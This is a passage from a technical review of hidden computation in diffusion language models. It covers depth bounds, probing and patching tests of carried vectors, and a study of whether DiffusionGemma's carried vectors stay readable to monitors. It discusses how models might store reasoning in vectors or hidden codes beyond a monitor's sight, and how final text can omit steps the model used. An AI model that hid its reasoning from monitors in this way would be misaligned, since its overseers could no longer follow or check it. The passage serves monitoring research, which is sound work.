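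Lee and colleagues trained a 14-layer version with 125 million parameters on school math problems whose solutions were written as short programs. Each training update used a random number of loops, from one to eight. With 16 loops, the model scored 8.5 percentage points higher on GSM8K than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total computation.

The looped model also beat an ordinary 21-layer model, by 2.7 points with 8 loops and by 3.4 points with 16. At least part of this lead may come from depth, although Lee and colleagues conclude that depth alone can't explain the improvement. The two models match only in the average compute used per training step. When solving problems, the looped model runs 28 layers with 8 loops and 44 with 16.

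Their Sudoku experiment isolates what happens within a step. They trained a one-layer network and made it fill the cells from left to right, so it couldn't begin with the easy ones. An ordinary one-layer model solved 10.9% of the puzzles, and the looped model with one pass solved 10.6%. In one puzzle they show in detail, the looped model's prediction for the whole grid had 24 errors after one pass, 7 after two and none after three. It corrected these guesses before writing them, so a record of the canvases would contain none of the mistakes.

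The network doesn't always need its full depth. In Lee and colleagues' language models, extra loops helped most in the middle of a run, when the canvas contained some context but still had many blanks. When Lee and colleagues stopped the loops once a pass changed the hidden states by less than 10%, the average number of loops on nine multiple-choice and reading tests fell from 12 to 4.9, while average accuracy went from 41.4% to 41.3%. An average step then ran about 20 layers instead of 34.

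### What a depth bound leaves out

Opaque serial depth, like the formula for hidden-state pathways, gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't measure how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

The count can also include operations that have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a left-to-right model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers has two loops that repeat a simple normalization many times, adding 12,200 to the total. Each normalization takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure a flaw in their measure. They suggest that a better version might weight paths by how much computation they contain.

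A low figure can also be misleading because text that counts as readable may still be hard to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a readable state is only a snapshot of the computation. A chatbot's chain of thought is often self-explanatory because it imitates people writing out their reasoning, but a text diffusion model may lose this advantage even if its depth is just as low.

Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that masked diffusion models' reasoning will be much less legible than that of left-to-right models, because it takes place across the whole text at once and the intermediate canvases are likely to look garbled. They expect large amounts of reinforcement learning to widen the gap. They think it could be reasonable to classify masked diffusion as having high opaque depth too, although their main definition doesn't.

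They describe an alternative rule that would also limit how many tokens a model may write in one run. It would allow one sentence at a time but not 10,000 tokens, and most diffusion models fall in between. A masked model that fills four positions per step would probably pass, while one that rewrites a 256-token canvas at every step might not. If the second model failed, its canvases would no longer count as readable, and 64 steps would again have a depth of 157,696, even if no vectors were carried between steps.

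Sheffield and colleagues left this limit out of their main definition because they don't currently expect it to matter much. They also mention an argument against the limit. If a model can write only a few tokens per run, training may reward it for packing more information into each token, which could encourage hidden codes in text that looks normal.

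## Tests of whether carried vectors hold more than the tokens show

Opaque serial depth can't show what a trained model puts into its carried vectors. Information theory offers a measure for that. Let x be the visible tokens, including the prompt, c the carried vectors, and y something they might record, such as the final text or an intermediate result. The conditional mutual information is

I(c; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c),

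where H is the remaining uncertainty about y in bits. If the visible tokens leave four equally likely values for an intermediate result and the carried vectors narrow them down to two, the vectors add one bit.

### Why it is hard to measure

The definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. If the prompt contains 3 × 12 − 7, such a reader can compute the intermediate result, 36, from the prompt alone. H(y | x) is then zero, and the vectors add nothing even if they store 36. A more useful measure assumes a reader with limited computing power, for example no more than a single run of the network uses. For that reader, 36 may be hard to work out from the prompt but easy to read from c.

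The measure is also hard to estimate. The same canvas rarely appears twice, so researchers can't collect many carried states for one x, and LLaDA's hidden states for 256 positions contain about a million numbers. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small predictor that guesses y from c, and compare it with a predictor that isn't given c. The resulting estimate will be too low if the probe is weak and too high if the comparison predictor is weak. Other tests change the carried state and measure the effect on the output.

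### Similar states in consecutive steps

Zhong and colleagues compared the final hidden states of consecutive steps in ordinary LLaDA-8B-Instruct. On ten GSM8K problems, the average cosine similarity stayed between about 0.96 and 0.99. They concluded that the old states could be useful to the next step, which was one reason they built CSRR.

Ordinary LLaDA carries no hidden states between steps, so the similarity of its states at consecutive steps isn't evidence of memory. The model wrote 128 tokens in 64 steps, changing only two positions per step on average. A network without memory computes nearly the same states from nearly the same input. The average similarity also includes the prompt and finished blocks, where the tokens don't change.

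High similarity doesn't rule out new information either. Xia and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.975 for the response in both LLaDA and Dream. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by a vector 22% as long as either one. With thousands of dimensions, a difference of that size could easily encode an intermediate result.

### Resetting Loopholing's state

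Jo and colleagues tested whether anything builds up in the state that Loopholing passes from step to step. They generated web text in 1,024 steps and reset the carried state every k steps. Each reset replaced it with a fresh state from one run of the model on the current canvas, as in training, rather than with zeros. The text improved as k grew, which gave the state more steps to develop between resets.

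This is stronger evidence than similarity, because the replacement contains what one run can compute from the canvas. If the carried state held nothing more, the resets should make little difference. Extra computation can't explain the result, because each reset requires another run, so frequent resets use more computation in total.

The carried state could still be accumulating only a better prediction. After 100 steps, it has been refined over 100 runs of the network, while a fresh state has had one. A control like Yoo and colleagues' test of self-conditioning would check this by running the network many times on the unchanged canvas at each reset. If the text became as good as it is without resets, the carried state had only saved computation.

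Jo and colleagues also compared predictions 20 steps apart. Loopholing's predictions changed more than an ordinary model's in the first half of a run and less in the second, and they were more confident throughout. The pattern fits a model that settles on a text and then keeps to it, but it doesn't show what the state contains.

### Removing one of the channels

Xia and colleagues set MetaState's memory to zero at every step. The averages in the table cover two mathematics and two coding tests.

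| Model and test | Plain model (%) | With MetaState (%) | MetaState, memory zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| LLaDA-Instruct, average | 44.6 | 47.3 | 35.9 |
| Dream-Instruct, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| Dream-Instruct, average | 56.7 | 59.9 | 59.3 |

On GSM8K, LLaDA with MetaState's memory zeroed scored 16 points below plain LLaDA, which has no added memory. MetaState doesn't change LLaDA's weights, so the damage must come from the added modules, which still adjust the input embeddings but without a useful memory. A trained model can thus come to depend on a memory that improved its score by only one point. Comparing only the last two columns would greatly overstate the memory's benefit.

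The paper groups this variant with others trained on the same data. If Xia and colleagues trained the variant with an empty memory from the start, its low score would point to failed training rather than dependence on the memory.

On Dream, about four fifths of the average gain remained without the memory. Most of the benefit apparently comes from the added modules, which can improve the input embeddings without storing anything from earlier steps. Xia and colleagues suggest that Dream stays more coherent from step to step on its own, but they measured its hidden states as no more similar between steps than LLaDA's. The memory vectors were larger on LLaDA and varied about three times as much. That fits LLaDA's greater dependence on the memory, although a vector's size doesn't indicate what it stores.

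*Loopholing All the Way* removes the tokens between steps instead. Its model, LAW, starts from random tokens, passes only a soft embedding of its last prediction to each following step, and chooses tokens at the end. It solved 96.5% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 91.0% for a uniform-state Loopholing model. The lead may come from LAW's training, since an early version with the same type of loss as Loopholing solved 85.3%, and a different loss raised this to 92.2%. Still, a soft embedding can evidently replace the tokens between steps on this task.

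Replacing the soft embedding with the last hidden state reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to below 1.5%. The hidden state can't contain less information than the soft embedding, because the soft embedding is computed from it. But the soft embedding is more like the token embeddings that the network already takes as input. A model can therefore fail when it receives a different vector, even if that vector still contains the information.

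### Reading the hidden states

The simplest probe is the model's own output layer. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) ran a masked model once on a question followed by 128 blanks and recorded the three most likely tokens at each blank. Across 100 prompts, the model made specific predictions at the first blanks, but at later blanks it mostly predicted common tokens, punctuation or the end of the text.

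Zhong and colleagues applied LLaDA's output layer to the hidden states of every layer. At masked positions, deeper layers were better at predicting the tokens that the model eventually wrote. These hidden states therefore contain information about the final text that the current tokens don't yet show.

Other positions can use this information during the same run, because attention also covers the hidden states at blanks. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the term "latent tokens" for tokens that the model predicts but doesn't yet write. However, probing with the output layer can miss an intermediate result that the model stores in a form unrelated to the next words.

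Xia and colleagues built a more specific probe for numbers in MetaState's memory. The probe is linear, so it can do little arithmetic of its own. At each recorded step, it ranks candidates that include numbers from the question, numbers already in the response, the correct values and wrong numbers of similar size. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct number counts as 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on.

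The controls rank the numbers at random, use a constant in place of the memory, or favor numbers from the question or the visible response. The table covers only numbers not yet visible in the response.

| Model and number sought | Memory | Best control |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, intermediate result | 0.588 | 0.363 |
| LLaDA, correct final answer | 0.326 | 0.219 |
| Dream, intermediate result | 0.546 | 0.349 |
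| Dream, correct final answer | 0.315 | 0.216 |

This is probably the published test that comes closest to measuring I(c; y | x) for an intermediate result. The memory clearly contains information about numbers that aren't yet on the canvas. But GSM8K solutions usually write out their intermediate results, so the memory may only contain a prediction of upcoming text. None of the controls probes the hidden states that the plain model computes from the same canvas. If a probe did equally well on those, the next step could get the numbers from the canvas without the memory.

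A probe can also recover a number that has little effect on the model's answers. The probe works almost as well on Dream as on LLaDA, yet zeroing Dream's memory lowered its GSM8K score by only half a point.

### Patching states to see whether the model uses them

Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses a hidden state by replacing that state with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The program saves a hidden state from the first prompt and inserts it at one layer and position while the network processes the second. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the inserted state was enough to change the answer.

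Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted the method to LLaDA-8B. They masked both the subject and the answer of a factual statement, so the network could no longer recall the fact. They then restored hidden states from a run in which the subject was visible, and calculated the indirect effect:

(p_restored − p_masked) / (p_visible − p_masked),

where each p is the probability of the right answer. If it is 0.80 with the subject visible, 0.05 with the subject masked and 0.65 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8.

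| What they restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward parts of the next eight layers | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

In the first layer, attention adds the relation's wording, such as "is in", to the hidden states at the subject tokens. The next eight layers use the result to look up the fact. In the first layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained when the subject tokens could attend only to the relation words, and none remained when they could attend only to masks. Guo and colleagues found the same process in Dream-7B.

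Patching works in masked diffusion models, but these experiments restore states within a single run and don't show what passes between steps. Restoring any one feed-forward part had an effect of at most about 0.03, but restoring eight together had a large effect, so a test that restores one part at a time can miss information spread over many. A test of carried vectors should therefore begin by replacing the state at every position.

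Some models reason in hidden vectors before they answer, and researchers have patched those vectors too. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) changes one input at a time, puts back hidden states from the unchanged problem, and measures how much accuracy recovers. Engels and colleagues also cite studies of such models in which patching changed the output as expected. The twin-question test of FLaRe was related, but FLaRe's latents encoded whole solutions and had no token canvas beside them.

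### A more decisive test

A stronger test would use a calculation whose intermediate result never appears on the canvas at any step. Engels and colleagues describe a task that comes close. DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In some successful runs, it first predicted the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. The task falls short of the stronger test because the 3 appears in the intermediate predictions, even though it is missing from the final text.

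Suppose one run of a model must answer 3 × 12 − 7 with only the final number, and another run must answer 3 × 11 + 5. The sampler leaves all answer positions blank until the last step, so they look the same in both runs. Partway through, the program replaces the first run's carried state with the second's, leaving the prompt unchanged. A final answer of 38 would indicate that the model used the inserted state, while 29 would indicate that it used the prompt.

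| Answer | Calculation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 36 − 7 | The model worked from its own prompt and ignored the inserted state |
| 38 | 33 + 5 | The inserted state already held the other run's final answer |
| 26 | 33 − 7 | The inserted state held 33, and the model continued from there |

An answer of 26 would be the clearest sign that a calculation had continued across steps through the carried vectors. Repeating the swap at different steps could show when the intermediate result appears and when the final answer replaces it. The calculation would have to be too long for one run, because otherwise the model could start again from its prompt and give the right answer without using the carried state.

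The test needs several controls. Swapping in a state from a differently worded question with the same intermediate result should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping in random vectors of similar size would show how much any unfamiliar state disrupts the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used random vectors this way on 32 word problems, and they did not reproduce the improvement from real states. The researchers would also have to clear any key-value cache of the response and count how often the model answers 26 without a swap.

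Such a test also solves the problem that the prompt determines the intermediate result. Suppose the program inserts one of two states at random, one holding 36 and the other 33, and the answer matches the inserted state 90% of the time in both cases. The choice is worth one bit, and the answer reveals

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

of it. The carried vectors must therefore hold at least that much information about which state the program inserted, and with the controls above, this would be information about the intermediate result.

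No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a diffusion language model that passes both tokens and hidden states from one step to the next. Relay and MetaState would be good candidates because their training rewards a step for storing what a later step needs. A negative result for Loopholing would be weak evidence about the other two, because its training lacks this reward.

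## DiffusionGemma: what its carried vectors contain

Researchers tested most of the pathways described so far on small models or added them to existing ones. DiffusionGemma is a much larger, released model, and carried vectors are part of its standard design. Google DeepMind built it, and researchers there have published the most detailed study of what those vectors contain.

### One step of DiffusionGemma

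Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model. For each block of text, the program fills a canvas with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and sets all carried vectors to zero. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, each denoising step then works as follows:

1. The network reads the canvas, the carried vectors, and the cached keys and values of the prompt and finished blocks. It outputs logits ℓ at every position.
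2. The program computes the probabilities p̂ = softmax(ℓ/τ). The temperature τ starts at 0.8 and moves towards 0.4 over 48 steps, which makes likely tokens even likelier.
3. At every position, the program computes the new carried vector z = FFW(Σ_v p̂_v E_v), where E_v is the embedding of token v and FFW is a small feed-forward network.
4. The program draws a token at every position, keeps the tokens at the most certain positions, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

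At the next step, the network's input at each position is the canvas token's embedding plus z. The sum inside FFW is a soft embedding, so this is a form of self-conditioning. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the vector as carrying "a memory of its prior predictions".

To choose which tokens to keep, the sampler sorts the positions by entropy, lowest first. It accepts a position if the entropies of those already accepted add up to at most 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90, it accepts the first four. It accepts the fourth despite its high entropy because the first three add up to only 0.09.

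At a rejected position, the new canvas token is pure noise, so only the vector carries the prediction forward. The vector usually adds little at an accepted position. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded 600 outputs and found that accepted tokens had an average entropy of between 0.002 and 0.012, depending on the task. At that level, one token typically has more than 99% of the probability, so the soft embedding is almost the same as that token's embedding. The vectors can also help the network distinguish finished tokens from noise, since the canvas has no mask symbols.

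The run stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same in two successive steps, or after 48 steps. It usually takes 12 to 16 steps. The program outputs the most likely token at each position and starts the next block with zero vectors, so only text passes from block to block.

### Two depth figures for one model

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state. They assumed a context of about 256,000 tokens.

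| Model | Do the carried vectors count as readable? | Depth bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | It has none | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, 48 steps | No | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the vectors count as unreadable, each step after the first adds 12,435 to the depth, which accounts exactly for the difference between the two DiffusionGemma figures. A typical run of 12 to 16 steps therefore has a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times Gemma's.

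The ratio of 28.6 may be too low. Both models send each token to a few of 128 specialized subnetworks, called experts, and the software sorts the tokens by expert to save time. The program that calculates depth counts this sorting, although the sorting doesn't affect the result. Sorting a 256,000-token context takes a longer chain of operations than sorting a 256-token canvas, so counting it probably inflates Gemma's depth more than the depth of a denoising step. Without the sorting, the ratio should be closer to 48, the number of steps.

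The bounds don't show how much of this depth the model uses. In one example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model had to write 20 binary digits, each determined by the two before it. It took seven steps and settled the digits roughly from left to right. A similar task, in which each digit depended only on digits in the prompt, took four steps. The model may have continued the calculation across steps in the first task, but it could instead have recognized the pattern, because the sequence repeats 0 1 1.

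### Cutting the vector down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether a short list of tokens could replace the full soft embedding. They tried two rules, one that keeps the k most likely tokens at each position and one that keeps every token with a probability of at least p. If K is the set of kept tokens, the new soft embedding is

s′ = Σ_{v∈K} p̂_v E_v + (1 − Σ_{v∈K} p̂_v) Ē,

where Ē is the plain average of all the other tokens' embeddings. The kept tokens retain their probabilities, and the rest of the vocabulary shares what is left equally. If "milk" has 0.5, "water" 0.3 and "tea" 0.15, and no other token reaches 0.03, the second rule keeps these three and spreads the remaining 0.05 over some 262,000 others. The rest of the vocabulary can then no longer carry a message in its individual probabilities.

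They applied the rules at every position and step on benchmarks in programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The model scored as well with either k = 8 or p = 0.03 as it did with the full vectors. The model never received the evenly spread remainder as input during training, so the experiment may even overstate how much it depends on the discarded probabilities.

The size of DiffusionGemma's embedding table suggests that each embedding has about 2,800 numbers, or about 45,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Naming eight tokens from the vocabulary takes 144 bits, at 18 bits each, and eight 16-bit probabilities take another 128. The shortened vector therefore holds at most about 270 bits per position, which is less than 1% of the original size but still about 15 times as much as one written token.

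Almost half of those 270 bits are in the probabilities, which stay real-valued. A person would read "milk 0.60, water 0.40" and "milk 0.61, water 0.39" as the same prediction, but the network receives different vectors. In principle, a model could use such small differences to store an intermediate result. There is no evidence that DiffusionGemma does this, and a simple test would be to round the kept probabilities to the nearest tenth. If the scores stayed the same, the printed list would contain nearly everything in the vectors that affects them.

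The choice of tests also limits what the result shows. The model could write out its reasoning before answering, and in this mode it writes an average of 6,445 tokens per problem on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. That is about 25 blocks, and only text passes from one block to the next. A long calculation can therefore go through the text, and little of it may need to stay hidden within a block. Problems that allow only a short answer, in a single block, would be a stronger test of the vectors. The scores are also averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether particular problems depend on the discarded information.

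### What the kept tokens are

A short list of tokens is readable only if the tokens mean something to a reader. Engels and colleagues therefore had the model answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They switched off early stopping, so every block took all 48 steps, and sorted the kept tokens into five groups. Each token went into the first group that fitted:

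- it is the final token at the same position;
- it is a final token at most 10 positions away;
- its embedding is among the 50 closest to that of the final token at the same position;
- its embedding is among the 50 closest to that of a final token nearby;
- none of these, which they treated as uninterpretable.

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fitted one of the first four groups, even in the earliest steps. With the top-8 rule, many did not fit, especially late in the run. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, and the other seven that the rule keeps may be little more than noise. Engels and colleagues still count these tokens as a concern because they can't rule out that the tokens carry hidden reasoning.

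The threshold is therefore the better evidence for readability. It keeps as many tokens as the prediction supports, from none to 33, and still preserves the benchmark scores.

The four groups are broad, together covering up to 21 positions with 51 tokens each, or about 1,070 different tokens. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match only about 0.4% of the time, but commas and words such as "the" match almost any English passage. Comparing the kept tokens with the final text of an unrelated answer would show how many matches come from common words alone.

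The two experiments also used different material. The shortened vectors worked on mathematics, code and science, while the token analysis used general conversations, where a model has less need to store intermediate results. Repeating the token analysis on the mathematics problems would remove this difference.

Many of the matches from nearby positions are words that the model predicts but hasn't placed yet. When it wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability across a long stretch of the function's description before settling on a position for it. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They didn't see it when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number is computed from the one before, presumably because the model couldn't predict later numbers before it had the earlier ones.

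### A digit that disappears

The clearest example of an unwritten intermediate result is the number sequence from the last section, in which the model had to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. The sequence resembled the Fibonacci sequence. In 5, 8, 13, 21, the model would write 13 as "1Gold", but the next number would still depend on 13.

In some successful runs, DiffusionGemma replaced the 3 only after the later numbers had settled. According to Engels and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do this task without writing out its reasoning. DiffusionGemma sometimes fails too, and "Gold" stays in second or third place while the 3 remains in the output.

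The 3 is missing from the finished text, but a person can find it by looking at the most likely tokens at every step. The example therefore supports the view that the vectors are readable, but it also shows that the final answer can omit something the model used. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary, but their evidence is the order in which the predictions appear. A direct test would be to remove the 3 from both the canvas and the carried vectors partway through and check whether the later numbers go wrong.

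The finished text also doesn't always show the order in which the model worked. When asked to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer first, DiffusionGemma predicted −1, then −15, and finally the correct −25. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the corrections to the reasoning that was forming further along the canvas. In the output, that reasoning follows the answer and looks like an explanation added afterwards.

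### Two versions of one sentence

In the second notable case, the model was asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, again with the answer first. At the third step, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a version with a one-digit answer and a version with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. An extra digit moves all the following words one position to the right. The table shows this with an invented sentence in which each digit is a separate token.

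| Position | One-digit version | Two-digit version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | squares | 2 |
| 3 | lie | squares |
| 4 | between | lie |

If both versions are equally likely, the soft embedding at the third position is halfway between "lie" and "squares". A printout shows both words at each position, but the reader has to work out that they belong to two versions of one sentence.

By the fourth step, the model favored the answer 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps, it filled in its reasoning and changed the answer to 8.

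Engels and colleagues find it somewhat concerning that a model can hold several candidate passages at once, because a monitor may struggle to connect the pieces. But the two versions in this example differed mainly in spacing. The researchers suspected that the model might also hold two sentences with different meanings, but found no convincing evidence.

### Monitoring and later analyses

Engels and colleagues also tested how well an AI monitor could judge the model's behavior from its written reasoning and answer, without seeing the carried vectors. One kind of test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the model. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning. But these answers spanned many blocks, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning within one block.

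A monitor that also read the vectors would have to process much more text, because a run of 12 steps would give it 12 lists of candidates for every finished token.

Asaria and colleagues studied the same model but recorded only which tokens the sampler accepted, when it accepted them, and the entropy of the prediction at each of those positions. They call the model masked, although it replaces rejected tokens with random ones. On mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, the sampler tended to accept tokens from left to right. The rank correlation between a token's position and the order in which it was accepted was 0.43 to 0.60, where 1 would mean strictly left to right. For JSON data, the correlation was close to zero.

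They also counted 4,524 cases in which the sampler accepted a token and later rejected it, an average of 7.5 per output. Such a token can disappear from the canvas while the vector still carries the prediction behind it. Anyone reconstructing the model's reasoning would therefore need a record of every step. But they didn't examine the vectors, so their study doesn't replicate the truncation result.

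The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* nevertheless cites both papers for its claim that the vectors map robustly to readable tokens and preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency". Engels and colleagues use that term for understanding the process that leads from one state to the next, as distinct from understanding each state. Their truncation test concerns only the states, and they consider the process harder to follow than in a left-to-right model.

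A later analysis, *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning?* (2026), comes closer to checking their result. It reports that the model largely kept its performance under the paper's own intervention, and it supports the conclusion that the model is highly monitorable. But it also reports cases where models can learn to use information held in vectors, and it cautions that the good result may hold only for diffusion models made, like DiffusionGemma, from models already trained on text.

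### Whether the vectors count as readable

Engels and colleagues conclude that the carried vectors are largely readable, which would justify the lower depth figure. They point out that even tokens may not show a model's real reasoning, and that labeling vectors as readable is more likely to miss something.

They also expect the result to depend on design and training. DiffusionGemma turns each prediction into an average of token embeddings before passing it on, which keeps the vector close to something meaningful in text. A model that passed its hidden states directly would lack this constraint. A much larger canvas would leave room for longer reasoning between readable outputs, and heavy reinforcement learning on final answers could change what the vectors mean. DiffusionGemma's training included some reinforcement learning, which evidently didn't make its vectors unreadable. They write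 in their forum summary, *How Transparent Is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters* (2026), that researchers will need new methods for translating vectors into ordinary language if future models' vectors are harder to read.

Sheffield and colleagues reject the lower figure because their rule doesn't count an average of several tokens as readable. They would classify the model as having high depth even if developers permanently limited the vectors to eight tokens, since the network would still receive an average. A limit of one token probably wouldn't change that classification either, because the program would add that token's embedding to the embedding of the token on the canvas, and their rule also excludes such sums.

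The disagreement is partly about what the measure is for. Sheffield and colleagues want a figure that developers can calculate before they train a model, when there are no vectors to examine. Engels and colleagues examined one finished model. Their findings could justify trusting that model's vectors somewhat more without changing how a developer should classify the next design.

The two groups also differ in how much they trust this kind of analysis. Sheffield and colleagues think it is worthwhile but doubt that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and they predict that it will work less well on larger models. The truncation and token experiments cover only one model size, so they can't yet test that prediction.
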